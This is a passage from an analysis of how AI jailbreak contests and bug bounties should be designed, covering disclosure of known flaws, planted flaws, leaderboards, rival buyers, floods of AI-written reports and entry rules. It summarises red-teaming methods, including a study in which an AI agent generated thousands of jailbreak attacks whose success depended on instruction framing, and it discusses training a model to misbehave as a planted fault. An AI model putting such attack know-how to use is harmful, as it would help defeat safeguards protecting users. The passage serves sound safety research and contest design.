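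If the second hunter learns that the flaw is in A or B, they search A, because half of 44 per cent is slightly more than all of 21 per cent. This adds nothing to the chance of a find, since the first hunter will certainly search A if the flaw is there. The first hunter then has to cover B and the second covers C, so nobody searches D. A 5 per cent bonus for flaws in B persuades the second hunter to search there, which frees the first to search D. This raises the chance of a find from 85 to 100 per cent and costs the organiser about 1 per cent of the prize on average.

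Finding that bonus requires knowing what each hunter knows, which an organiser rarely does. The result also guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists, and others may be worse. In another example from Bavly and colleagues, the same prizes and clues allow one equilibrium in which hunters always find the flaw and another in which they find it 75 per cent of the time. Bavly and colleagues suggest that the organiser recommend a search plan, which hunters will follow voluntarily if the conditions hold.

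They also assume that everyone searches at the same time, which suits a short contest better than a standing bounty. Suppose a flaw is in one of three areas, with chances of 35, 33 and 32 per cent, and one hunter knows nothing while the other knows whether it is in the first area. If they search at the same time, they can cover all three areas. If the uninformed hunter goes first, they take the likeliest area and the other takes the second. Nobody searches the third, so the chance of a find drops to 68 per cent.

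### Flaws the organiser already has on file

The case for disclosing known flaws is stronger than the case for disclosing weak areas. A weak area may hold flaws the organiser wants to learn about, but reports of flaws already on file add nothing.

In a variant of the two-area example, the organiser already knows the soft area's flaw and won't pay for it. If hunters don't know which area has the known flaw and choose at random, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one searches the useful area, and the organiser learns of 0.225 new flaws on average. If the organiser tells them about the known flaw, both search the useful area and the average rises to 0.3. Each hunter's expected winnings also rise by a third, which should attract more people.

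Keeping known flaws secret reduces the value of every advertised prize. If a hunter thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that any flaw they find is already on the organiser's list and will earn nothing, a $7,500 bounty is worth $4,500 to them. Publishing the list would encourage participation as much as keeping it secret and raising the bounty to $12,500.

Duplicates are becoming more common as hunters use similar AI tools. Willy Tarreau, who works on Linux kernel security, said in a comment posted by Willison (2026) that the project was receiving 5 to 10 reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier, and that most of the new reports were correct. He said cases of two people finding the same bug now occurred every day, which had never happened before. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reports that Linus Torvalds,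 who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" and advised people who find a bug with AI to assume that somebody else has found it too.

Some platforms are trying to catch duplicates without publishing the known flaws. Ng reports that Immunefi, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, introduced a tool in November 2026 that can flag duplicates before a hunter submits a report. This saves the organiser time and spares the hunter a wasted submission, but only after the hunter has done the search. Anyone who could check unlimited guesses with such a tool might also work out which flaws the organiser knew about and hadn't fixed.

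Disclosure can also attract people by convincing them that there is something to find. In the earlier model with two potential searchers, evenly spread costs, a one-in-two chance of success and a prize of 0.5, each person searches with a probability of 24 per cent if everyone is certain that a flaw exists. The probability is 12 per cent if they think there is only an even chance of one. An organiser that reveals an old weakness may therefore draw people who expect to find related ones.

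The main drawback of disclosing known weaknesses is that attackers can read about them too. If a weakness can't be fixed until the next model, describing it publicly could do more harm than the duplicate reports it would prevent. An organiser can instead show the full list to vetted participants under a non-disclosure agreement, or publish only general categories.

### The rule that known issues earn nothing

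GitHub publishes a list of ineligible categories of finding. In *Raising the bar* (May 2026), it complained that many reports described findings already on the list. It now closes these reports as "Not Applicable", which can damage the sender's reputation score on HackerOne, according to Help Net Security. Hunters can check the list before they start, and attackers learn little from it because GitHub doesn't regard these types of finding as serious.

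OpenAI's announcement of its Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or return information that people can easily find with a search engine. The exclusion therefore depends on what the model produces, not on how many people know about the flaw. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* describes the rule more broadly, reporting that the program excludes issues that are easy to find or already widely known.

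The difference affects what a hunter should look for. A little-known jailbreak that produces public information earns nothing under OpenAI's wording but could qualify under a rule that excludes widely known issues. A famous method would not qualify under that rule, even if it still produced dangerous information.

A rule against known issues also means that a report's worth can differ from the danger of the flaw. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates a technique higher if it is public, but the company has no reason to pay a bounty for a public technique because it doesn't need anyone to report it.

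Such a rule works best if it names flaws narrowly and hunters can check it in advance. Hunters can't be sure what "widely known" covers, and an organiser that decides this after reading a report has a reason to be strict. Banning a whole area is too broad. If the organiser in the original two-area example pays nothing for the soft area, both hunters move to the hard one, and the organiser learns of only 0.3 flaws instead of 0.8.

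### Steering people together or apart

Often the organiser doesn't know where the flaws are, but its own tests give it some idea. *Diversification and Information in Contests* (Lemus and Temnyalov, 2023) examines whether the organiser should share these results, given that they may be wrong.

In their model, several approaches look possible but only one will work. Participants divide their effort among the approaches, and one of those who worked on the right approach wins the prize. Putting more effort into that approach improves a participant's odds. In equilibrium, the total effort is V × (n − 1)/n, where V is the prize and n is the number of participants. Each approach gets a share of that effort equal to the chance participants give it of being right, so an approach with a 40 per cent chance gets 40 per cent of the effort. Information about which approach is likely to work therefore changes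 how participants divide their effort but not the total.

The organiser benefits only from effort on the right approach, and each extra unit of that effort adds less benefit than the last. If the added benefit falls slowly, the organiser prefers people to concentrate on the most promising approach and should share whatever it knows. If the added benefit falls quickly, the organiser may prefer people to spread out, especially when two approaches look about equally good.

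The size of the prize can decide which matters more. Suppose five participants are looking for a flaw in one of two areas. People think there is a 40 per cent chance that it is in the first area. The organiser can run a test that points to the right area 75 per cent of the time. Total effort x in the right area finds the flaw with probability 1 − e^(−8x), so the returns to effort fall quickly.

- With a prize of 0.6, publishing the test result raises the chance of a find from 85.4 to 86.6 per cent.
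- With a prize of 1, publishing it lowers the chance from 95.6 to 94.4 per cent.

With the larger prize, people already put enough effort into the likelier area, and revealing the test result would mostly draw them away from the other area. If the test were wrong, too few people would be looking in the right place. For a prize of 0.8, the best policy is to reveal only part of the result.

Lemus and Temnyalov prove that, under certain conditions on how returns diminish, larger prizes and more participants both call for less disclosure. The organizers of a small contest on a tight budget should therefore say where the model seems weakest, while those running a large contest with generous prizes have more reason to withhold this information. In the example, the better choice helps by only about one percentage point in either case, so a mistake would matter little.

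Sharing information can also save money. If the organiser in the same example also chooses its prize, its best prize without disclosure is 0.356, which gives it a payoff of 0.33. With the best disclosure policy, it can cut the prize to 0.321 and raise its payoff to 0.37. An organiser that sets the prize first and considers disclosure later would miss this saving.

In the model, the prize is the same whichever approach succeeds, and Lemus and Temnyalov observe that virtually all contests work this way. Bounties, however, often vary the prize. Google pays different amounts for the same flaw in different products, so it can tell people where flaws are likely and use its prices to keep them spread out.

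### Planting a flaw

An organiser can plant a flaw to remove doubt about whether there is anything to find. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach and colleagues propose doing this in software and offering a prize for the planted flaw. The organiser learns nothing from its discovery, but the extra prize attracts people who may also find real flaws.

One planted flaw is enough. Planted flaws serve only to attract searchers, and a prize for the easiest one gives people more reason to take part than the same money divided among harder flaws.

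Gersbach and colleagues give an example with two searchers, shown here with one unit set at $10,000. Each searcher's cost of searching is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10,000. There is a 50 per cent chance that a real flaw exists, and if it does, each searcher has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. Finding the flaw is worth $20,000 to the organiser, who has only $5,000 for prizes.

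| | Whole budget on the real flaw | Budget split with a planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for the real flaw | $5,000 | about $3,400 |
| Prize for the planted flaw | none | about $1,600 |
| Entry threshold | $1,212 | $2,222 |
| Chance of finding the real flaw, if it exists | 12% | 21% |
| Organiser's average payoff | $882 | $1,111 |

The planted flaw helps because everyone who searches is sure to find it, so a dollar offered for it attracts more people than a dollar offered for a flaw that may not exist. With more than about $9,400 to spend, the organiser could attract the same people by raising the prize for a real flaw, and planting one would add nothing. Planting is most useful when the budget is small compared with the value of the finding and a real flaw is likely to exist.

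The result depends on people searching for both flaws at once. If someone can find the easy planted flaw in an hour and leave, the organiser pays for that hour and learns nothing from it. The organiser would do better to plant the flaw where people will reach it only after exploring the parts of the product that matter.

Hunters also need to trust the organiser, which could describe a real flaw as planted in order to pay the lower prize, or announce a planted flaw that doesn't exist. A notary could confirm the planted flaw in writing. Gersbach and colleagues also suggest technical methods:

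- The organiser encrypts the original and altered code and sends them to participants, who receive the keys from a trusted third party when the contest ends.
- It publishes a cryptographic commitment, which reveals nothing about the flaw but prevents the organiser from changing its story later.
- It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the flaw exists without revealing where it is. Participants can check this before they start, but producing such proofs for practical software is still difficult.

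Planted flaws can also help an organiser decide which reports to read first. Earlier research cited by Gersbach and colleagues found that less than a quarter of submissions on major bounty platforms were valid. The organiser could start with reports from people who have found the planted flaw, since they have shown some skill. It could also use the flaw to estimate how many people are searching. If trials show that half of those who try find the flaw, and 30 participants report it, about 60 people probably searched. This estimate works only if everyone who finds the flaw has a reason to report it, so the organiser would have to reward more than the first finder.

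The proposal covers only software, and planting a flaw in a language model would be much harder. An engineer can add a faulty block of code, know what it does and delete it after the contest. A language model's behaviour comes from its training, so a developer would have to train it to misbehave under certain conditions. The developer couldn't be sure how hard the fault would be to find, or whether the training had weakened other safeguards. The developer would also need a separate copy of the model for the contest, to avoid exposing ordinary users to the fault, and the results might not apply fully to the model the public uses.

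An easier option is to plant the flaw in the software around the model, such as the permissions on an AI agent's simulated tools. This would suit a contest about agents, but in a contest about jailbreaks it would attract people with software skills.

A developer could also use a real, known but unfixed weakness to attract searchers. In the model, this works like a planted flaw, since the organiser gains nothing more from its discovery. The developer could describe the weakness to a referee in advance and offer a small fixed payment for finding it. This conflicts with the rule that known issues earn nothing, and it makes sense only if the developer can't afford a larger prize for new flaws.

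### What the instructions suggest

Instructions can steer people even if they reveal no known weakness. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports a November 2026 experiment on this and reviews 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions simply asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others named one risk and listed its subcategories.

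The researchers started with five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the Korean university KAIST. They rewrote each to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. An AI agent used each version to generate 100 attacks on each of five models that anyone can download. Of these 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another AI model judged whether each had succeeded.

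The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. A broad instruction named only the kind of harm, an intermediate one named a subcategory, and a specific one added a particular example of that harm.

| Kind of harm | Broad | Middling | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people's autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
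| All | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Moderately specific instructions had the lowest success rate overall, but only because of the results for psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. The researchers suggest that explicitly naming a grave physical harm triggers refusals in well-guarded models. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time and more detailed ones about 5 per cent.

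Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7 per cent, compared with 14.4 per cent without) and less often when they defined the harm explicitly (15.1 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent without). This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't add or remove these features themselves, so the differences could come from something else in the five original texts. Attacks also succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. The main patterns held when the researchers used a more advanced commercial model as the attacker or the target.

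In the researchers' statistical analysis, the kind of harm affected the odds of success almost as much as the target model did. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of target model. If a contest finds few flaws of a certain type, the reason may therefore be how the organiser described the task.

The study had no human participants, so a contest organiser should be cautious about applying its results. Defining a harm in detail may make an AI attacker more reluctant, but it probably wouldn't have that effect on a person competing for money. The study also counted successful attacks without measuring how many different weaknesses they exposed. Examples could raise the success rate by encouraging imitation, which would give the organiser more duplicates. An organiser could test this by randomly giving participants instructions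 with or without examples and comparing how many distinct weaknesses each group finds.

### Announcing successes during a contest

Once a contest begins, the organiser learns things participants don't, including whether anyone has succeeded. In the earlier two-week example from Halac and colleagues, hiding the first week's results and sharing the prize equally raised the chance that someone would succeed. Their general model shows when this works better than announcing each success and paying only the first finder.

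In that model, everyone searches continuously, and the organiser still wants only one success. Secrecy keeps people who have failed hopeful, and sharing the prize means a later success still earns something.

Paying only the first finder is the best choice if the organiser announces successes, and equal sharing is the best choice if it hides them until the end. The choice between the two combinations depends largely on whether people would keep searching if they knew that others had already succeeded:

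- If searching would still be worth its cost for someone who knew that every rival had succeeded, the organiser should hide successes and share the prize.
- If it would not be worth its cost even with one successful rival, the organiser should announce successes and pay only the first finder.
- Between these cases, the best contest may begin by announcing successes and paying the first finder. If nobody has won by a date fixed in advance, it switches to hiding successes and sharing the prize.

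Suppose that a participant finds a flaw, if it exists, at a rate of 0.6 per week of work, that a week's work costs $900, and that the prize is $10,000. With six participants, an equal share is about $1,667 and a week's work is worth about $1,000, so it is best to hide successes and share the prize equally. With 20 participants, an equal share is $500 and a week's work is worth $300, so the organiser may need to switch partway through. If the prize were $2,500, a week's work would be worth only $750 even for half the prize, and announcing successes would be better.

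Hiding successes helps most when people seriously doubt that the flaw exists. If they were certain it existed, they would have nothing to learn from each other's failures, and it would be best to announce successes to participants competing for one prize. The gain can be small. In one example from Halac and colleagues, participants start out 90 per cent sure that success is possible. Announcing successes gives an 87.5 per cent chance of a find however many people take part. Hiding them and sharing the prize raises this to at most 89.9 per cent, with four participants.

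A participant who finds a flaw might tell rivals about it, hoping to discourage them and keep a larger share of the prize. But this would also prove that the flaw exists, which could make rivals work harder. If the prize is worth working for even when split among everyone, the second effect is always stronger, so successful participants have no reason to tell. Proving a jailbreak to rivals would also usually mean showing them how it works, and a claim without proof would convince nobody.

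When an organiser hides successes, people keep working on a flaw it already knows about, and it has to run the contest until the deadline. If it fixes the flaw in the meantime, the remaining participants can no longer find it and may guess why. An organiser that fears attackers will find the same flaw within days should announce the success, close the contest and start fixing the flaw.

The advice also differs when the best submission wins. Chen, Knyazev and Chen (2019), in *Information disclosure in dynamic research contests*, study contests in which people search privately for innovations and each submit their best one for a single prize. They find that revealing submissions is the best of a natural set of disclosure policies when the contest has no fixed end. A standing challenge that rewards the best attack may benefit from announcing the current leader without publishing the attack.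 A contest with a deadline for breaking a strong model may do better to reveal nothing.

### What a live leaderboard reveals

A live leaderboard shows successes as they happen. Gray Swan has combined live rankings with prize pools split among everyone who breaks a model. Halac and colleagues show in their two-week example that, if the organiser wants just one success, announcing successes while sharing the prize equally never does better than paying only the first finder. People may wait for others to show that a break is possible, and those who keep going after the first success add nothing. Gray Swan wanted many attacks, so extra successes were useful. A developer looking for a single universal jailbreak shouldn't copy this combination.

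A leaderboard that lists results for each model shows everyone which models are soft, and this can crowd hunters onto them, as naming the soft area did in the two-area example. Fixed pools partly counteract the crowding, because each break pays less as more people succeed, but they may not prevent it. In the two-area example, each area had a fixed prize that finders shared, and both hunters still chose the soft area. With two hunters, equal pools are not enough to spread them out if one area is more than twice as promising as the other.

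The organiser could make the pools for tougher models larger from the start. Adding money later to unclaimed pools would also attract people, but hunters who expected this might delay reporting a flaw until the prize grew. A published timetable would not remove that temptation, though the risk that a rival reports the flaw first would limit it.

If public results show that nobody has broken the toughest target after two weeks, participants may decide it can't be broken and give up, even if a flaw exists. An organiser could publish rankings only for the easier targets and divide the toughest one's prize among everyone who breaks it by the deadline. The organiser would also have to leave those successes out of the overall scores until the end, because a sudden jump in someone's total would reveal them.

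If the organiser prefers to pay only the first finder, it should announce a win immediately. OpenAI's GPT-5 biology bounty had two first-finder prizes, the smaller one for a team that needed several prompts to get all ten questions answered. Announcing that someone had won the smaller prize would have let other teams stop competing for it and shown them that the safeguards could fail on all ten questions, which is a reason to keep trying for the larger prize.

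## How do rival buyers, entry rules and floods of reports change the design?

In most of the models so far, hunters report whatever they find because the organiser is the only buyer. In practice, a finder may be able to sell a flaw elsewhere, publish it or use it. In The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, Alfredo Pesoli, chief executive of the Italian start-up Bynario, estimated that a flaw his company found in Apple's macOS in 2026 would fetch $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. According to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*, Uber once paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, although its publicly listed bounties went no higher than $10,000.

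### A race for the same flaw

Oyama and colleagues take their race between honest researchers and attackers from *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024). A company first commits to a release date and its bounties. Researchers and attackers then decide, at the same time, how hard to search. A researcher who finds a severe flaw first receives the bounty and the credit, but if an attacker finds it first, the company suffers the damage.

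V is still the bounty and n the number of researchers, but W, the value of the finding, is now the damage an attacker would do with it. The new symbols are m, the number of attackers; G, what the flaw is worth to an attacker; R, what the credit is worth to a researcher; and f, the chance that the product contains a severe flaw. In this simplified version, searching with intensity x costs researchers and attackers the same amount, ax²/2.

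1. Each person starts with an equal chance of being first, 1/(n + m). Every unit of intensity beyond the average of their rivals adds another 1/(n + m).
2. A further unit is therefore worth f(V + R)/(n + m) to a researcher and costs ax, so x = f(V + R)/(a(n + m)).
3. By the same reasoning, an attacker searches with intensity fG/(a(n + m)).
4. If the flaw exists, the chance that an attacker finds it first is

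m/(n + m) × [1 + nf(G − V − R) / (a(n + m)(n + m − 1))].

A larger V makes this smaller. The attackers in step 3 search as hard as before, but they lose more often because the bounty has made the researchers faster.

Suppose two researchers face two attackers, f is 0.5, and a is 2 with money measured in units of $10,000. The flaw would do $300,000 of damage and is worth $80,000 to an attacker, and the credit for reporting it is worth $40,000 to a researcher. With no bounty, an attacker gets to the flaw first 58 per cent of the time. The company's best bounty is $50,000, which lowers that chance to 48 per cent. The company's average cost when a flaw exists, including the bounty, falls only from $175,000 to about $169,800, because the company now pays for some reports that researchers would have made for the credit alone.

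The best bounty in this version is

V = (W + G − R)/2 − a(n + m)(n + m − 1)/(2mf).

The best bounty therefore rises by $5,000 for each extra $10,000 that an attacker could make from the flaw, and falls by $5,000 for each extra $10,000 of credit.

The race matters only if both sides are looking for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite estimates by the research organisation RAND that two parties find the same software vulnerability within 90 days in under 1 per cent of cases, and within 14 years in about 40 per cent. A developer that blocks one jailbreak may also leave many similar ones open, so finding a single jailbreak before an attacker does may prevent less harm than the model assumes.

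### Hunters who could be attackers

Gal-Or and colleagues decide in advance who is honest. In *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, it depends on the price. Each hacker has some gain from misusing a flaw, and reports it if the bounty is at least as large. This sorts hackers into three groups:

- Cooperative hackers would gain so little from misuse that they search only because there is a bounty.
- "Coopetitive" hackers would attack if there were no bounty, but report the flaw if there is one.
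- Competitive hackers attack either way.

A bounty can pay for itself by winning over hackers who would otherwise sell the flaw, even if the company's own staff are better at finding flaws than any outsider. But the same reward also goes to people who were never a threat. Suppose a breach would cost $30,000, and the company's own team and one hacker who could sell the flaw for $20,000 are equally likely to find it first. Without a bounty, the company loses $15,000 on average. A $20,000 bounty wins the hacker over and cuts the average cost to $10,000. But if the bounty also attracts nine casual hunters, each as likely as the others to be first, the company pays out ten times in eleven, at an average cost of about $18,200. With more than two casual hunters, offering no bounty would cost less.

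An organiser that cares more about security than money should still welcome the casual hunters, because having a flaw reported is always better than having it used in an attack. The paper suggests this may be why the US Department of Defense invited hackers from several platforms to its "Hack the Pentagon" programme. A company that wants to limit costs can pay less for easier work. Apple, for instance, pays at most half the maximum reward for a basic proof of concept without a working exploit.

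Attackers may also search harder once a bounty exists. The bounty gives the company less reason to search for flaws itself, so attackers face less competition from its staff, and this can outweigh the added competition from new hunters. In the model, the product still ends up safer overall, but only because the company keeps doing much of its own searching. A developer shouldn't treat a bounty as a replacement for its internal red team.

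### When the rival buyer is an audience

Few jailbreaks are likely to sell for as much as a macOS exploit. Many finders probably weigh a bounty against a job offer or the attention they could get from a widely shared post or a conference talk. Someone who values a widely shared post at $2,000 won't accept $250 to stay silent. If the jailbreak is out of scope, as in OpenAI's public safety programme, reporting it earns nothing, so even a little attention is worth more. GitHub similarly holds users responsible for prompt injection through content they chose to give an AI tool, so a finder has little to gain by reporting it.

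Competing with publication costs an organiser less than competing with a criminal buyer, because the organiser can let the finder report the flaw and publish it later. A non-disclosure agreement prevents this. In the example with two researchers and two attackers, if secrecy removes the whole $40,000 value of the credit from publishing, the best bounty rises to $70,000, attackers win 52 per cent of the time instead of 48, and the company's average cost rises by $20,000.

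In this model, an organiser that adjusts its bounty still gains from secrecy, but only when publication would cost it more than the credit is worth to the finder, which here is $40,000. Publishing a working method for getting help with a biological weapon would easily cost the organiser more than that, but publishing a prompt injection that the developer has already fixed probably would not. Gal-Or and colleagues suggest releasing limited details before a fix and fuller ones afterwards, and Gray Swan's 30-day ban on sharing attacks is a simple version of this.

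Confidentiality agreements cost most when they also bind researchers who win nothing. Suppose a researcher has a 5 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak and a 50 per cent chance of finding a partial one that would be worth $3,000 to publish. An agreement that forbids publishing the partial one would cost the researcher $1,500 on average, and the organiser would have to raise the top prize by $30,000 to compensate. Promising $3,000 for each partial result would cost the organiser the same on average and would be better for researchers who dislike risk. In OpenAI's biology bounty, awards for partial results are discretionary, so applicants can't count on them.

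### Reports that cost almost nothing to write

Rival buyers are a reason to pay more, but a flood of AI-written reports has led some organisers to pay less or stop paying. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the data-transfer tool curl, told Computer Weekly (*Vulnerability reports*, 2026) that more than 15 per cent of submissions used to be real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5 per cent in 2025, when the number of reports doubled. He ended the bounty in January 2026. The project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

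Larger organisations had the same problem. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* reports that the bounty platform's triage queue grew by 334 per cent in three weeks, and blames AI for making convincing reports easy to write when they still take a lot of work to check. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that Intel suspended a programme that had paid up to $100,000 per flaw, although Intel hasn't confirmed that AI reports were the reason.

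The flood of reports also contains more real findings than before. The Russian platform Standoff received 18,400 reports in the first nine months of 2026, more than double its total for all of 2025, according to Kommersant's *Баги от ума* (2026). It accepted 48 per cent more reports than in the same months of 2025, and confirmed high and critical flaws rose by 68 per cent, to 1,334. An organiser that blocks the flood may therefore lose serious findings.

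A simple calculation shows why people send poor reports. Let v be the share of a person's reports that are valid, and D a deposit that they lose if a report is invalid. Sending one more report pays if

v × V > cost of writing it + (1 − v) × D.

If 5 per cent of someone's reports are valid and the bounty is $2,000, each report is worth $100 on average. That wouldn't pay for a day's work, but it would more than pay for a few minutes with an AI tool. A deposit of slightly over $105, forfeited if the report is invalid, would make such reports unprofitable. An expert whose reports are valid 60 per cent of the time would, on average, earn $1,200 in bounties and lose $42 in deposits per report.

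Cantina, another platform, lets programmes require a deposit and gives $10 as an example. With a $2,000 bounty, that would deter only people with fewer than one valid report in 200. Oyama and colleagues report that Cantina refunds deposits on reports made in good faith, which protects honest hunters but requires someone to judge good faith. The team behind Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, is stricter. According to Ng, researchers must permanently destroy one unit of the currency for each report they want considered for a bounty, so an honest hunter whose report turns out to be a duplicate loses as much on it as a spammer would.

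A cap on the number of reports doesn't distinguish between good and bad hunters, and it restricts the most productive ones most. According to Sims's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, Apple limits how many reports a researcher can have open at once and makes anyone who reaches the limit wait 30 days. Bynario had reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks, and Apple's system initially blocked it from reporting five of them. One of these was the flaw Pesoli valued at up to $200,000, which could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Researchers can ask Apple for a higher limit, and Apple has since contacted Bynario.

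### Rules that only researchers obey

Attackers don't file reports, so they pay no deposits and face no caps on reports. Oyama and colleagues base their model of anti-spam rules on this difference. They add to the race a participation cost that only researchers bear and a triage cost that the company bears.

In the main calibration, a company that ignores triage costs faces ten attackers and attracts about 26 experts with a bounty of 20.5 units. If stricter rules raise the cost of taking part from 0.128 to 0.175 and the bounty stays the same, the number of experts falls to 9. The remaining experts search 17 per cent harder because they have fewer rivals, but total searching by researchers falls by 60 per cent. Attackers win more races, which costs the company more, while triage and bounty payments fall.

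| Triage burden per unit of searching | Company's cost before the rules | Company's cost after the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 |

The rules hurt the company if its triage burden is below about 0.21 and help it if the burden is higher. The break-even burden is higher for companies with more to lose. If an exploit would do 100 units of damage instead of 30, it rises to 0.85, partly because the stricter rules then drive away every expert.

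In this calibration, a company that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from the rules. It can reduce the number of researchers by lowering the bounty, which saves money, whereas the rules do so by making participation more burdensome. With a triage burden of 0.2, the company responds to the rules by raising its bounty from 17.3 to 19.7, but it keeps only 6 of its 15 researchers and its total cost rises by 3 per cent. Oyama and colleagues found an exception when people would take part without any bounty, because the company then can't reduce their number by paying less. This may apply to AI programmes that attract many hobbyists.

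The model's biggest omission is junk reports. It assumes every report comes from a genuine expert, so it includes the drawbacks of entry rules but not their benefit, which is keeping junk out. Lowering the bounty may also do little to stop a flood that began when AI tools improved. Stenberg said that leaving HackerOne had "an immense impact" on the number of reports curl received, but he stopped paying and changed platforms at the same time, so it's unclear how much the money mattered.

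A platform that tracks success per researcher would miss this harm and see an improvement, because in the calibration each remaining researcher's chance of winning a race rises from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent. Oyama and colleagues offer a safer test. A rule certainly helped if the savings on triage and bounties exceed the damage from one exploit multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. If a rule saves $400,000 a year and valid severe reports fall from 12 to 8, it helped as long as an exploit costs less than $100,000. If exploits cost more, the test is inconclusive.

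Filtering reports well is better than discouraging people from sending them, provided the filter rarely rejects a genuine finding. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* reaches a similar conclusion. Penalties for invalid reports make researchers spend more time checking and less time searching, which can leave a company worse off if its own team is weak. Technology that speeds up handling helps any company, as long as it isn't too expensive. HackenProof, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, told Ng's publication that AI now triages 70 per cent of its reports without human help.

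Jailbreak reports should be easier to filter than software bug reports, because a script can replay the prompt and an AI judge can score the answer, as in Gray Swan's contests. A script can easily replay an unreliable attack 45 times, which would be a burden for a person. AI developers therefore have less need than software companies for deposits, caps or a 50 per cent reliability rule.

### Open, vetted or two-stage entry

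Attackers also avoid the burden of vetting. By the reasoning of Oyama and colleagues, vetting should do the most harm where the stakes are highest, yet developers use it mainly for biology, a high-stakes field. The best justification is that vetting protects what the organiser gives participants. Anyone can try to jailbreak a public model, but a participant in a biology bounty may also receive test questions, scoring guides or an account that the developer won't ban for dangerous prompts.

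*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* finds a similar problem with safe harbours, which are promises not to sue people who test a system in good faith. They encourage honest hunters, but can leave a company worse off if attackers can claim the same protection. To address this, Amazon requires testers to use accounts that identify them. An AI developer could likewise relax its bans only for registered accounts, without vetting everyone who wants to search for flaws.

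A bounty can also use the open first round and invited final suggested earlier for leaderboards. GitHub (2026) adopted a version of this two-stage design in July, and describes its public programme as a feeder for its invited one. Hunters without a track record can send up to four reports at first. To qualify for an invitation, a hunter needs one critical finding, two high ones, four medium ones or seven low ones. Invited hunters earn $20,000 instead of $5,000 for a high finding, and $7,500 instead of $2,000 for a medium one.

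The invitation is part of the prize because GitHub pays members more. A hunter who expects to find one high and two medium flaws in the next year gains $26,000 from being a member, while someone who sends careless reports gains nothing. GitHub can therefore cut its public rates and still attract people who plan to stay. But it is easy to qualify with low findings, since seven are enough. They earn only $1,750 in public rewards and are probably the easiest kind to find with AI. The gap in pay also encourages hunters to hold flaws back. A hunter with one critical flaw and one high one earns $15,000 more by reporting the critical flaw first and keeping the other until the invitation arrives. GitHub could remove this incentive by paying new members the difference on anything they reported while qualifying.

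The next table compares the designs using invented numbers. Of the 1,000 people who want to take part, 20 are skilled and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw. The others have no chance. Each participant sends five reports, which cost $50 each to check. Vetting by CV admits 50 people, including 8 of the skilled ones, because it misses people like the lawyer who led Gray Swan's first contest. An automatically scored qualifier also admits 50, including 16 of the skilled ones.

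| Entry | Chance of a find | Cost of checking reports | Misuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 88% | $250,000 | Attackers see everything the organiser discloses |
| Vetted by CV | 57% | $12,500 | Lowest, but rejected applicants owe the organiser no secrecy |
| Two-stage | 81% | $12,500, plus the qualifier | Attackers must qualify and pass checks to see sensitive material |

The organiser can also tell finalists more than it could tell the public, including known weaknesses, the full severity scale and sample questions. If this raised each skilled finalist's chance of finding the flaw from 10 to 13 per cent, the two-stage design would find it 89 per cent of the time, about as often as open entry. But if automatic checks cut the cost of checking a report to $2, checking all the reports from open entry would cost only $10,000, and the two-stage design would be worth using only when the organiser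 had something sensitive to share.

In the qualifier, entrants should try to break an older model whose weaknesses the developer already knows, so that a script can score the results and nobody learns anything new about the current model. The developer can leave identity checks and secrecy terms until the final, when entrants already know they have a good chance of winning.

Theory gives little help with the number of finalists. Gal-Or and colleagues conclude that a company should invite fewer researchers than there are attackers, or about half as many if there are many attackers, because extra rivals weaken each researcher's incentive. Their derivation appears to be mistaken, because it uses the formula for the best bounty, which changes with the number of researchers, and then treats the bounty as fixed. In the earlier example, adding a third researcher at the same $50,000 bounty lowers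 the attackers' chance of being first from 48 to 38.5 per cent and saves the company about $23,500. The model also gives every searcher some chance of winning however little they do, so it probably overstates the value of a crowd.

Attackers can exploit flaws in a public model while a two-stage contest is still running, so the developer should accept reports of severe flaws from anyone throughout the contest and pay for them at the finalists' rate.

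## What does an unclaimed prize say about a model?

An unclaimed prize is good evidence of strong safeguards only if somebody would probably have claimed it had the safeguards been weak. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it cited an external bounty that had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", according to ITPro. The terms of Anthropic's standing bounty, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, list continuous assessment of its safeguards among the aims. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited hunters to attack filters that the company had not yet deployed and was building to meet its safety standard for more capable models.

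### How far silence should lower a belief

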